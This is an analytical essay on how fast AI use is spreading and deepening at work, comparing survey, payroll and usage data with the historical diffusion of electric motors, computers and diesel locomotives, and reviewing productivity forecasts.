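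Alternatively, early users may have been the people with the most to gain, and later ones may never use AI as much. Bick and colleagues have some evidence against this. Outside factors that made people more likely to use AI at work also predicted more use at home, as one would expect if a skill carried over. This evidence is only suggestive, because those factors may have affected home use in other ways.

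AI use has deepened much more clearly in some occupations than on average. Besides the rise in computer and mathematical jobs, Bick and colleagues report that the share of hours assisted by AI in finance and insurance rose from 7.0% in the second quarter of 2025 to 9.7% a year later, although it had reached 11.0% in between. Use per adopter is rising slowly, and perhaps only in the jobs that already used AI the most. AI looks more like an appliance on this test than on any of the others.

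### Are people handing over more of the work?

Hours of use understate how much work people delegate to AI, so delegation must be measured separately. Anthropic's reports on the use of Claude are the longest public record of delegation, but they cover only Anthropic's customers. A programmer who switches from ChatGPT to Claude therefore shows up as new use, and the mix of customers changes from one report to the next.

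In the chat product, the share of "directive" conversations, where people simply hand over a task, rose from 27% in the first report to 39% in August 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the share had dropped to 32% by November. The wider category of automation rose from 41% to 49%, then fell to 45%.

Some of the August peak came from Appel and colleagues' switch to a newer Claude model for classifying conversations. When they classified the same conversations with the previous model, automation came to 45% instead of 49%, which removes about half of the apparent rise since the first report. They still found a real increase in directive use across many occupations.

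Delegation did not resume its rise in the next sample. Anthropic (2026) reports that by February 2026, augmentation had increased slightly in the chat product, and automation had fallen sharply in the traffic businesses send to Claude from their own software. Customers who had signed up at least six months earlier were also much less likely than newer ones to use Claude in a directive way, and more likely to work through tasks with it. Claude rated their conversations as successful more often, by about four percentage points after controlling for the task, the model and the country. If experience taught people to delegate, these customers should have been more directive than newer ones.

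But these percentages describe conversations, and much of the delegated work now happens elsewhere. Coding in particular has shifted from the chat product to Claude Code, so the chat data has lost some of the tasks that people were most willing to delegate. Anthropic wrote in June that sessions increasingly consist of long jobs Claude carries out as an agent. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, Claude made more of the decisions in Claude Code than in chat. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully, and the rest from a different mix of outputs.

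The shift of work from chat to agents is probably the strongest sign of deepening in Anthropic's data, but no published series measures how much of its customers' work has shifted. The share of chats in which people delegate tasks is a poor substitute for that measure, and it shows no clear trend.

### Do new kinds of use appear?

When homes got electricity, new appliances arrived before earlier ones had finished spreading. The closest equivalent for AI would be a growing list of tasks people use it for.

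Anthropic tracks the share of jobs in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. The cumulative share was 49% in November 2025 and had barely changed by February 2026, and nearly all the tasks in the February sample had appeared before. But the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, so use became more varied among the tasks already seen. Some of that change came from coding moving elsewhere and from new customers asking about sport and home repairs, which is weak evidence of deeper use at work.

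The number of tasks is also a weak measure of novelty. Anthropic matches each conversation to the US government's list of occupational tasks, and matching work to an old list can't identify new kinds of work. Bick and colleagues also point out that the software classifying a chat usually doesn't know the user's occupation, so it tends to choose generic tasks. A lawyer editing a contract is drafting a legal document, for example, but the software may classify the chat as editing written material. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fall under that task, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs whose official descriptions include it.

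In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they did with generative AI. About two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, and no task was above 70%. So even where AI is clearly useful, many people doing the same work don't use it, and adoption could grow without any new uses. But the ranking of tasks by adoption rate stayed stable across the surveys, so use did not shift towards a different kind of work in those nine months.

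The new uses that do appear are mostly in software that businesses connect to AI. Automated sales work, such as researching potential customers and drafting emails to them, at least doubled its share of Anthropic's business traffic between November 2025 and February 2026, as did automated work monitoring markets and proposing trades. Office administration had grown from about 10% to 13% of that traffic in the previous three months. AI passes this test among businesses that build it into their software, but the evidence is mixed among people who use chat assistants.

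### Do users build on it?

Baily and colleagues list many products that depend on generative AI, including coding assistants, versions of ChatGPT for particular fields such as law, a tool that turns documents into discussions, and software that helps robots map their surroundings. AI agents that make appointments or submit insurance claims are a more recent example. Light bulbs also led to some inventions, such as central power stations, but developers have already built many products on AI models in about four years. AI clearly passes this half of the test.

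New processes are much rarer. Some of the examples in the 2025 paper predate ChatGPT, such as a contract-review system that a bank credited in 2017 with saving 360,000 hours. The paper also cites a McKinsey survey in which 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their earnings. Baily and colleagues note that earlier kinds of AI spread mainly among companies that had been digital from the start and had little to rearrange, and they expect such companies to lead again.

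Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees often said the most valuable uses were those for which they had changed roles and workplaces. Manufacturers said similar things about electric motors in 1901, and both accounts have the same weakness, since enthusiastic customers are likely to report gains.

Anthropic is an extreme case. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the AI agents employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Individual employees produced more after they adopted new AI tools. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week, so they began building tools to monitor the agents instead.

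Anthropic has far more AI experts than most companies and sells the product, so its experience is a poor forecast for an ordinary firm. But it shows that today's models allow deeper use than most surveys find. An appliance near saturation would not have such a large gap between its heaviest users and everyone else.

### Does it keep improving?

AI passes this test most easily. Generative AI has matched human performance on one kind of task after another, so researchers have had to keep writing harder tests. Baily and colleagues care more about improvement that does not simply come from spending more. Through 2024, better methods halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months. Hardware also improved, from a \$349 graphics chip in 2007 that performed 0.3 trillion calculations a second to a \$299 chip in 2024 that performed 15.1 trillion, nearly sixty times as many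 per dollar.

Light bulbs also got better and cheaper for decades, so improvement alone does not make a general-purpose technology. Improvement deepens use when it makes more tasks worth handing over. Appel and colleagues found that businesses connecting their software to Claude were not very sensitive to price, and that their most common tasks tended to cost more than the less common ones. For these customers, better models are probably more likely to deepen use than cheaper ones. Appel and colleagues also suggest that some firms would first have to organise their data so that a model could use it, a problem that better models may not solve.

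Spending on data centres is weaker evidence of deepening AI use than it looks, because companies build them for the much greater use they expect. Baily and colleagues warn that when similar expectations proved wrong in the past, the unused capacity did substantial damage.

### Does it speed up research?

Baily and colleagues give examples of AI helping researchers at every stage, from repairing incomplete images of distant galaxies to drafting grant applications. Their quantitative evidence is less direct. The number of AI-related patents in the United States has been about 50% higher since 2019, but these patents cover AI itself, not things AI helped to invent, and the rise came before ChatGPT. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI close to words such as "research" or "discover" in their communications, but this may only mean that the topic is fashionable.

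Scientists' own use is better evidence. From the worker survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate that people in the life, physical and social sciences used generative AI during 3.9% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2025 and 10.1% a year later. The estimates fluctuate because they cover few people, but an increase of that size is probably at least partly real.

AI already has a large effect on AI research. Anthropic's staff write more code per person than before, and some of that code is used to make better models, so AI is helping to improve AI. It therefore passes this test too, although its effect on other sciences is harder to measure.

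Even so, Baily and colleagues warn that economy-wide growth might not rise. The gains from earlier computing, including older kinds of machine learning, may be fading, and generative AI would first have to replace them. Ordinary productivity growth in the next few years therefore wouldn't show that AI is like the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while its adoption was spreading.

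### What jobs and pay reveal

If AI were already doing much of the work in some occupations, employment or pay there should have started to change. The two best-known studies of this seem to disagree.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots should affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2% two years after the release.

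That result is precise but compatible with a good deal of AI use. The Danish users reported saving about 3% of their time. If half of that saving had turned into higher pay, earnings would have risen by 1.5%, too little for the study to rule out. The result is strong evidence that AI was not doing a third of the work in these jobs by the end of 2024, but only weak evidence about whether it was doing a twentieth.

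Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. They raised the estimate to 16% in a November revision. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole firm, so the result does not simply reflect technology companies hiring fewer people of every kind. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

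The decline was already under way in September 2023, when less than 4% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, so it is hard to attribute the whole decline to AI. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom in software probably account for some of it, and could have hurt junior staff most even within a firm. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found that the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work. That finding relies on Anthropic's classification of chats by occupation, the kind of measure Bick and colleagues criticise.

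The two studies can both be right. Humlum and Vestergaard mostly measured outcomes for people who already had jobs, but a firm that needs fewer people can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone or cuts pay. The companies that Anthropic interviewed in 2026 described this pattern of few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff. A 2026 Federal Reserve study by Crane and Soto, cited by Baily and colleagues, found that growth in demand for computer programmers slowed noticeably after the release of ChatGPT.

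The evidence of an effect on employment is therefore strongest for programmers, whose assisted hours have also risen most clearly, which makes it more plausible that AI use has begun to deepen in software. In most other occupations, pay and employment show little sign that AI does much of the work. But the Danish records end in 2024, before most firms had tried AI agents, so repeating the study with 2026 records would be a much better test.

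## How fast would tasks be automated if AI followed earlier technologies?

A forecaster can estimate how soon AI could take over much of people's work by measuring how fast an earlier technology spread and applying the same speed to AI. The result depends heavily on whether that speed describes the breadth or the depth of adoption.

### Turning two readings into a speed

On a logistic curve, the time adoption takes to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling depends only on the speed $b$:

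$$\text{years} = \frac{2\ln 9}{b} \approx \frac{4.39}{b}$$

With a 100% ceiling, $b$ is the change in $\ln\frac{F}{1-F}$ between two readings, divided by the years between them. Electric motors' share of factory power was 5% in 1899 and 82% in 1929, so the logarithm rose from −2.94 to 1.52. A change of 4.46 in 30 years makes $b$ about 0.149, and at that rate the climb would take between 29 and 30 years. Motors actually spread faster than the fitted curve at first and then slowed, and the climb took about 36 years according to the census figures.

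The Census Bureau's survey, BTOS, gives the cleanest pair of readings for AI. Kent Applied lists 17.3% of firms using AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% about 46 weeks later. With the same 100% ceiling, $b$ is 0.50 and the climb takes about nine years. On the narrower question that the Bureau asked before November 2025, use rose from 3.7% to about 10% in two years, which implies a climb of between eight and nine years. The new wording greatly raised the measured level of use but barely changed the estimated pace.

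The nine-year figure is an average of noisy numbers. At the pace firms adopted AI between the first and second blocks of six surveys under the new question, going from 10% to 90% would take 15 years, while at the pace between the third and fourth blocks it would take seven.

| What the figure measures | First reading | Second reading | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors' share of US factory power | 5% in 1899 | 82% in 1929 | 30 |
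| North Carolina cotton mills using any electricity | 5% in 1905 | 83% in 1926 | 20 |
| US employees using a computer at work | 25% in 1984 | 56% in 2003 | 62 |
| US firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% in late 2025 | 24.6% in autumn 2026 | 9 |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% in late 2024 | 6.3% in spring 2026 | 15 |

The 62-year figure for computers is too long because it assumes that use at work would eventually reach 100%. Growth slowed in the 1990s because many jobs did not need a computer, and a curve with that ceiling can fit the slowdown only by stretching out for decades. With a ceiling of 60%, the same two data points give 28 years.

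### Like with like

The first and fourth rows measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that AI is spreading more than three times as fast as electricity did. The first row is a share of power, so a factory with one small motor beside a large steam engine added little to it, whereas BTOS counts any use of AI.

The cotton mills are a better match for BTOS, since a mill counted as electrified if it used any electricity. They took 20 years, though they were one industry in one state. The closest AI equivalent to motors' share of horsepower is the share of working hours in which people use generative AI, which is growing at a 15-year pace. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* notes that adoption rates alone cannot show AI's effect on productivity, which also depends on how intensively workers use it. On both breadth and depth, AI is therefore spreading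 about twice as fast as electricity did.

Measuring adoption by hours probably overstates AI's adoption compared with that of motors. A motor did all the work of turning its machine, but a worker who consults a chatbot for part of an hour still does most of the work herself.

### What the speeds imply for working time

In the spring of 2026, people used generative AI in 6.3% of American work hours. The table projects that share along four paths. On the appliance path, the number of weekly users keeps growing at the pace of the past two years, but the average user never spends more than today's 16% of working time with AI. On the other three paths, the share can rise to 100%. One follows the speed at which factory motors spread, another the growth in AI-assisted hours since late 2024, and the third the spread of diesel locomotives, which took nine years on average to go from 10% to 90% of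 a railroad's fleet.

| Path | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling | 2030 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliance: more users, no deeper use | 16 | 16% | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| Factory motors | 30 | 100% | 11% | 23% | 56% |
| AI-assisted hours at their recent pace | 15 | 100% | 18% | 56% | 96% |
| Diesel locomotives | 9 | 100% | 32% | 90% | nearly 100% |

The appliance and factory-motor paths give the same figure for 2030. They stay within half a percentage point of each other until then and begin to separate only around 2032. If AI-assisted hours reach 11% in 2030, that would be consistent both with AI saturating and with AI being at the start of a forty-year transformation. Use per worker would distinguish the two paths much sooner, because it does not rise at all on the appliance path.

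Hours of AI use can be converted roughly into the share of work automated. Workers reported saving 2.2% of their time in the spring of 2026, or about 21 minutes for each hour in which they used AI. If that ratio holds, AI would save 5% of working time by 2036 on the appliance path, 8% on the motor path, 19% at the recent pace of AI-assisted hours and 31% on the diesel path. The share of work that AI takes over would rise by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points a year. The ratio will probably not hold, and these estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because someone who delegates a whole job to an AI agent saves far more than 21 minutes per hour spent with it.

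### When did AI's clock start?

Another method compares technologies at the same age. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) does this for electricity, computers, the internet and AI, counting each one's age from its first usable product. The starting points are the transmission line from Niagara in 1896 for electricity, the first mass-market machines in 1977 for computers, the commercial opening in 1995 for the internet, and the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 for AI.

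Counting this way, 25% of American employees used a computer at work after seven years, and 46% after sixteen. Use of the internet at work reached 42% after about six years. In the second quarter of 2026, seven years after GPT-2, 45% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs. AI is therefore spreading at about the pace of the internet and much faster than the computer. Electric motors accounted for only a tenth of factory power after eight years, but that figure measures the depth of adoption rather than its breadth, as the others do.

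The choice of 2019 is debatable because few people outside the field had heard of GPT-2. Esposito and Zhang identify two other milestones for each technology, a scientific breakthrough and a mass standard. The breakthroughs were the microprocessor in 1971 for computers and AlexNet, an image-recognition program, in 2012 for AI. The mass standards were the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The table shows how long each technology took to reach about 45% of workers, counting from their dates. The last column scales the decade in which computer use at work rose from 46% to 56% to estimate how long the same rise would take for AI.

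| Clock starts with | Computers | Generative AI | How many times faster AI was | When AI would reach 56% of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (1971, 2012) | 22 years | 13.5 years | 1.6 | 2032 |
| First usable product (1977, 2019) | 16 years | 7 years | 2.2 | 2031 |
| Mass standard (1981, 2022) | 12 years | 3.5 years | 3.4 | 2029 |

AI is ahead of the computer in every row, by a margin that ranges from modest to large. Mixing start dates from different rows gives misleading results. AI looks slightly slower if its start date is 2012 and the computer's is 1981, but six times as fast if AI's later start date is paired with the computer's earlier one.

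The dates in the last column are probably too late. If workers keep adopting generative AI at the rate of the past 18 months, adoption will pass 56% in 2027. The computer timeline also tracks only how many workers used computers, so it doesn't show how much a computer did for the 25% of employees who had one in 1984.

### Forecasts that borrow a diffusion curve

Economists have built the same kind of comparison into forecasts of productivity. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, published a forecast for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, in September 2025. He multiplies a chain of shares:

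1. Tasks that generative AI could do mostly by itself account for 40% of labour income.
2. Firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those tasks, which makes just under 10% of GDP.
3. Automating a task saves about 25% of its labour cost, the average from studies of customer service, programming, writing and similar work.
4. The savings arrive gradually, as firms adopt.

Arnon assumes that the second figure grows to about 15% of GDP over two decades and the saving to 40%. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the gain in total factor productivity is smaller than the product of those numbers. He estimates that the level of productivity will be 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of 0.2 in 2032, then fades as adoption saturates.

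In the fourth step, Arnon takes the timing from personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which 40 to 50% of workers were using by the end of its first decade. These figures measure breadth, by counting users or, for smartphones, industries in which at least 2% of job advertisements mentioned the technology. But he needs a measure of depth, the share of worthwhile tasks that firms have automated. Where researchers have measured both, as with machine tools in British engineering, depth ran well behind breadth, which makes his forecast too fast. On the other hand, generative AI had reached 45% of workers within four years of ChatGPT's release, about six years ahead of the path he borrowed, which makes his forecast too slow. It is hard to say which error is larger.

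The assumption that firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of exposed tasks matters more than either. Arnon takes this share from a 2024 study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and applies it to everything that language models do. If the share were 60%, every figure in the forecast would be about 2.6 times as large. His model also leaves out new products, new kinds of work and any effect of AI on research.

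Exposure, the share of working hours in which people could use AI, also caps adoption. If it never exceeded 40%, the factory-motor path in the earlier table would reach 18% in 2036 instead of 23%, and 31% in 2046 instead of 56%.

### Acemoglu's estimate and its successors

Arnon took his method from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over a decade. Acemoglu put exposure at 20% of GDP, half of Arnon's figure. Both used the same ratings of how much of each task a language model could do, but Acemoglu left out tasks rated 50 to 90% and gave less weight to those rated 90 to 99%. He thought most exposed tasks were of low value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both.

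That estimate is now mostly out of date. The ratings behind it describe what GPT-4 could do in 2023, and AI agents now finish jobs that no model could attempt then. Labour makes up roughly 60% of costs, so if all the time that American workers said they were saving by the spring of 2026 had turned into output, productivity would already have been about 1.3% higher, nearly twice Acemoglu's total for ten years. Much of the saved time has surely not turned into output, and executives report very little effect so far. But it would be odd to forecast 0.7% by 2034 when workers already report saving enough time to raise productivity by nearly twice that.

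Later estimates are mostly higher, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares several. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain in total factor productivity at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and the OECD puts the gain in output per worker at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. The top of both ranges is nearly twenty times Acemoglu's figure. Aghion and Bunel started from the same study of exposed tasks as Acemoglu, but they made different assumptions about the depth of adoption, meaning how many of those tasks firms will automate profitably and how soon.

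### What panels of experts expect

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy, including direct forecasts of the depth of AI adoption. The median expert expected generative AI to assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a betting page that reproduces the panel's question, the experts expected 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027. A quarter of them expected more than 30% in 2030, and a tenth expected more than 40%. The general public's median forecast for 2030 was 10%.

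The measured share was 6.3% in spring 2026, close to the experts' forecast path. If AI-assisted hours keep growing at their recent pace, they will exactly match the experts' forecast for 2030, so the median expert seems to expect the present trend to continue. The public's forecast is close to the adoption paths of the factory motor and the appliance, while the forecasts of the most optimistic quarter of experts are close to the path of the diesel.

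The panel made those forecasts in 2025. By spring 2026, its members had raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They would probably also give a higher figure for work hours, but a general rise in expectations does not show how much higher.

Karger and colleagues asked a related question of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the public. The median member of each group expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in official and private forecasts. Economists gave, on average, a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but still forecast growth close to past rates. They cited base rates, slow adoption and the record of general-purpose technologies. Because many of the economists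 were relying on the same history, their agreement with a forecast based on electricity is not independent support for it.

Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists expected growth of only 3.5%. Most of the disagreement among the experts was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. People who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 can still differ widely about how much of the work it will do.

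### What firms expect

Yotzov and colleagues distrust historical analogies for AI. They argue that the technology is changing too fast for extrapolation, that it may be unlike any earlier one, and that no single forecaster knows how it will affect every industry. So they asked executives, who know their own firms, for forecasts and added up the answers.

Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. The job losses would total about 1.75 million across the four countries by 2028. American employees asked the same question expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

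The executives expect a gain of 1.4% in three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year. That is about five times the 0.09 points that Arnon forecasts AI will add in 2027. The comparison is not exact because the executives were estimating sales per employee, which also rises when firms buy more equipment, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. About nine in ten of the same executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years, so they were forecasting a sharp break from their own experience.

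Esposito and Zhang simulate an economy in which AI makes computing 50% more efficient, either at once or over seven years. A sudden improvement cuts hired hours by 4.6%. A gradual one cuts them by at most 0.23%, and they recover within about seven years as existing firms expand and new products arrive. American payrolls show nothing like the sudden decline, but the gradual one would be too small to distinguish from no effect.

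### How good are firms at predicting their own use?

Three-year productivity forecasts have no track record yet, but forecasts of AI use do, because firms in the BTOS survey report whether they expect to be using AI in six months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26 and 22% expected to use it within six months.

The firms' forecast was nearly right. The share averaged about 21% across the surveys from late April to mid-July 2026, a gain of three of the four points they had expected. Over the next twelve weeks it averaged 23.3%, passing the forecast a little late. Earlier predictions had also been close. At the start of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and Federal Reserve (2026) figures show that actual use was in line with that by the end of June. Goldschlag, of the think tank EIG, points out that expected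 use began to rise in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Actual use sped up about six months later, as firms had expected.

The survey's predictions were less accurate over the full record. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Highfill and Samuels compared them with later use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and recently close to their forecasts. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. Even in late 2025, firms in finance and in professional services underestimated how quickly their industries would adopt AI.

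The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the same research, gives an average error of less than two percentage points. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI grew by only about two points in a typical six months of 2025 and by less before that, so a prediction of no change would have had an error of about the same size.

Firms can therefore predict the direction of their own adoption half a year ahead, and they have started to get its size about right. It is much harder to say whether they can predict the effects on productivity and jobs three years ahead. Those forecasts concern the depth of adoption, for which BTOS has no comparable series, and they require executives to predict reorganisations that most have not begun.

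### The technologies nobody compares AI with

Every speed in this section comes from a technology that succeeded. Researchers compare AI with electricity, computers and the internet because nearly everyone ended up using them and because records of their spread exist. These comparisons leave out products that stalled at 5% adoption.

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* shows how the selection happens. Epoch measured how long American households took to adopt various technologies, and found that the time needed to reach 70% of households had fallen from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000. It fitted this trend only to technologies that reached 70%, which left out any that levelled off lower. Epoch acknowledges the bias and argues that it does not change the conclusion. That seems right about whether adoption has been getting faster, but the bias matters a great deal for predicting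 how far a new technology will spread, because every technology in the sample reached at least 70% of households.

Although the trend was drawn only from technologies that succeeded, it was still about four times too slow for ChatGPT, at least for breadth of adoption. Extended to 2022, it predicted that ChatGPT would take about eight years to reach 10% of Americans and ten and a half to reach 30%. But 10% of Americans were using it every week after just under two years, and 30% about six months later.

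The industrial robot is the most useful of the slower cases Goldschlag lists, because it was not a failure. General Motors installed the first one in 1961. Sixty years later, 12% of American manufacturing plants used robots, and the share was 31% among makers of cars, aircraft and other transport equipment. Robots took over a lot of the welding and painting in plants that suited them, but most other plants never adopted them. Deep automation by AI might follow the same course, with AI doing most of the work in software and customer service and little elsewhere, while nearly everyone uses a chatbot.

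The choice of comparisons may also create a bias the other way, making AI look slower than it would with a fair sample of technologies. Electricity and the computer are favourite comparisons partly because they were slow to raise productivity, a puzzle that led economists to study them. Diesel locomotives replaced steam without puzzling economists much, and they rarely appear in articles about AI.

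The histories are therefore best used to estimate how long deep automation takes if it happens, not how likely it is. The factory motor, for example, gives an estimate of 30 years. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance that use per worker stops rising, and who otherwise expects the motor's speed, should expect AI to be in use for about 19% of working hours in 2036. With the same odds and the diesel's speed, the forecast is over 50%, which is the average of two very different outcomes, 15% if use per worker stops rising and 90% if it doesn't.

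## Why might AI not follow the earlier pattern?

Forecasters who expect AI to be adopted as fast as factory motors or diesel locomotives assume that it will face similar delays, some of which may not apply. Factory owners waited for a power supply, corn farmers waited for a better tractor, and AT&T had to rebuild much of its business around dialling. AI needs little new equipment, improves every few months and may be able to do some of the reorganising itself. But it also faces delays that motors did not, because it can produce wrong answers that look right, and the law often requires a person to be responsible for the result.

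### The equipment is already there

Appel and colleagues attribute AI's fast spread partly to existing infrastructure. People can use it on computers and phones they already own, by typing or speaking, without special training.

Whether this advantage extends to depth depends on why factories electrified slowly, which is disputed. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that the main barrier was the supply of electricity, AI should deepen quickly, because its supply is already in place. If David is right that the slow part was rearranging the factory, existing equipment mainly helps the breadth of AI adoption. American figures so far fit David better, since the number of users has grown much faster than the time each one spends with AI.

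Another reason may be that existing equipment suits shallow use. A chatbot needs only a web browser, but an AI system that processes a firm's invoices needs the invoices, the supplier records and permission to change them. Businesses that have made such connections use AI differently. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of the traffic that businesses sent to Claude from their own software as automation, compared with about half of the conversations in the chat product. Some of that gap reflects which firms choose to connect their systems and for which tasks.

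### Improvement without a new purchase

A firm that subscribes to an AI service usually gets better models through the same subscription, so a task can become worth handing over to AI without the firm buying anything new. By contrast, a farmer who owned a Fordson tractor had to buy a new model before he could weed corn by machine.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of the tasks that AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, up from every seven months earlier. In March 2024, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes.

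Better models alone do not seem to be enough to deepen use. If the length of the tasks they can complete doubled every four months, it grew more than tenfold between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, yet the time saved per user in worker surveys hardly changed. The surveys may miss some delegated work, but most people bring short tasks to a chat assistant, such as rewriting an email, and these gain little from a model that can work alone for a day.

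The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a similar explanation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that adoption means using a technology, not just having access to it. A company can release a product to everyone on the same day, but people still need time to change their habits and learn to avoid its mistakes.

### Can AI do its own installing?

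In the past, firms relied on skilled workers to figure out how to use a new technology in their own business. Appel and colleagues report a suggestion by the economist Anton Korinek that AI could speed up its own spread if it can do this work itself.

AT&T's conversion to dial telephones suggests how far this might go. An AI agent could now do much of the office work on the company's list, such as compiling new directories, rewriting the billing system and answering customers' questions about dialling. But it could not rewire the exchanges, and regulators would still have to approve the new prices.

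Software is the best place to test Korinek's idea, because programmers' materials, tools and results are all on a computer. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code going into the company's products. By the second quarter of 2026 it wrote more than 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In September it wrote over 90% of code contributions, according to Anthropic's amended securities filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The fastest railroads in Mansfield's study took three or four years to go from 10% diesel to 90%, while Anthropic made a similar shift in about a year and a half.

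A share of code, like a share of horsepower, can rise because the total grows. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90% of that, the remaining 10% would still be over 4.5 times as much code per engineer as in 2024. Claude's share therefore doesn't show that people at Anthropic write less code by hand. Better evidence comes from an employee who told the company they had not written any for about five months.

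The volume of code is also a poor measure of how much faster the company's research moves. In the second quarter the figure was eight times the 2024 level, so it rose more than fivefold in a single quarter. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR, an independent evaluator, said in a November 2026 review that the report understated the acceleration, but even a doubling would be far smaller than the growth in code.

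A broader measure of depth is the share of research that Claude directs. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's estimate that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings, and people supervised the work that Claude led. A logistic curve through the two estimates would pass 50% by about October 2026, so the next published figure should show whether that pace has lasted.

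### Is an AI developer a guide to other firms?

Besides its expertise, Anthropic has advantages that most firms lack. It controls its own computing capacity, and it can change a model that doesn't suit its work. Errors in code are also easier to find than errors in a contract or a diagnosis, because programmers can test code by running it.

But deep use of AI in software is spreading beyond AI companies. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people and reports that signs of coding agents now appear in more than twice the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as in late 2025. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. People in computer and mathematical jobs as a whole use generative AI for only about six hours of a 40-hour week, so heavy users are a minority even among programmers, and they are presumably the ones with the most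 to gain.

The gap is much wider outside software. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each business user of Claude who does not write code. That is about 1% of salary for an employee paid $6,000 a month. Running agents all day would probably cost more.

The software case shows that AI use can deepen within a firm much faster than diesel use did, at least when the work is digital, the results are easy to test and the staff are willing. It is much weaker evidence where those conditions don't hold.

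### Errors that someone has to catch

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind modern AI.

One reason is that complex models can fail in ways their developers do not foresee. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so in the test data it was partly predicting something a doctor had already noticed.

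Self-driving cars show how long it can take to remove such errors. More driving produced better data, which improved the cars, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the process took over two decades because safety limited how quickly companies could expand each round of testing.

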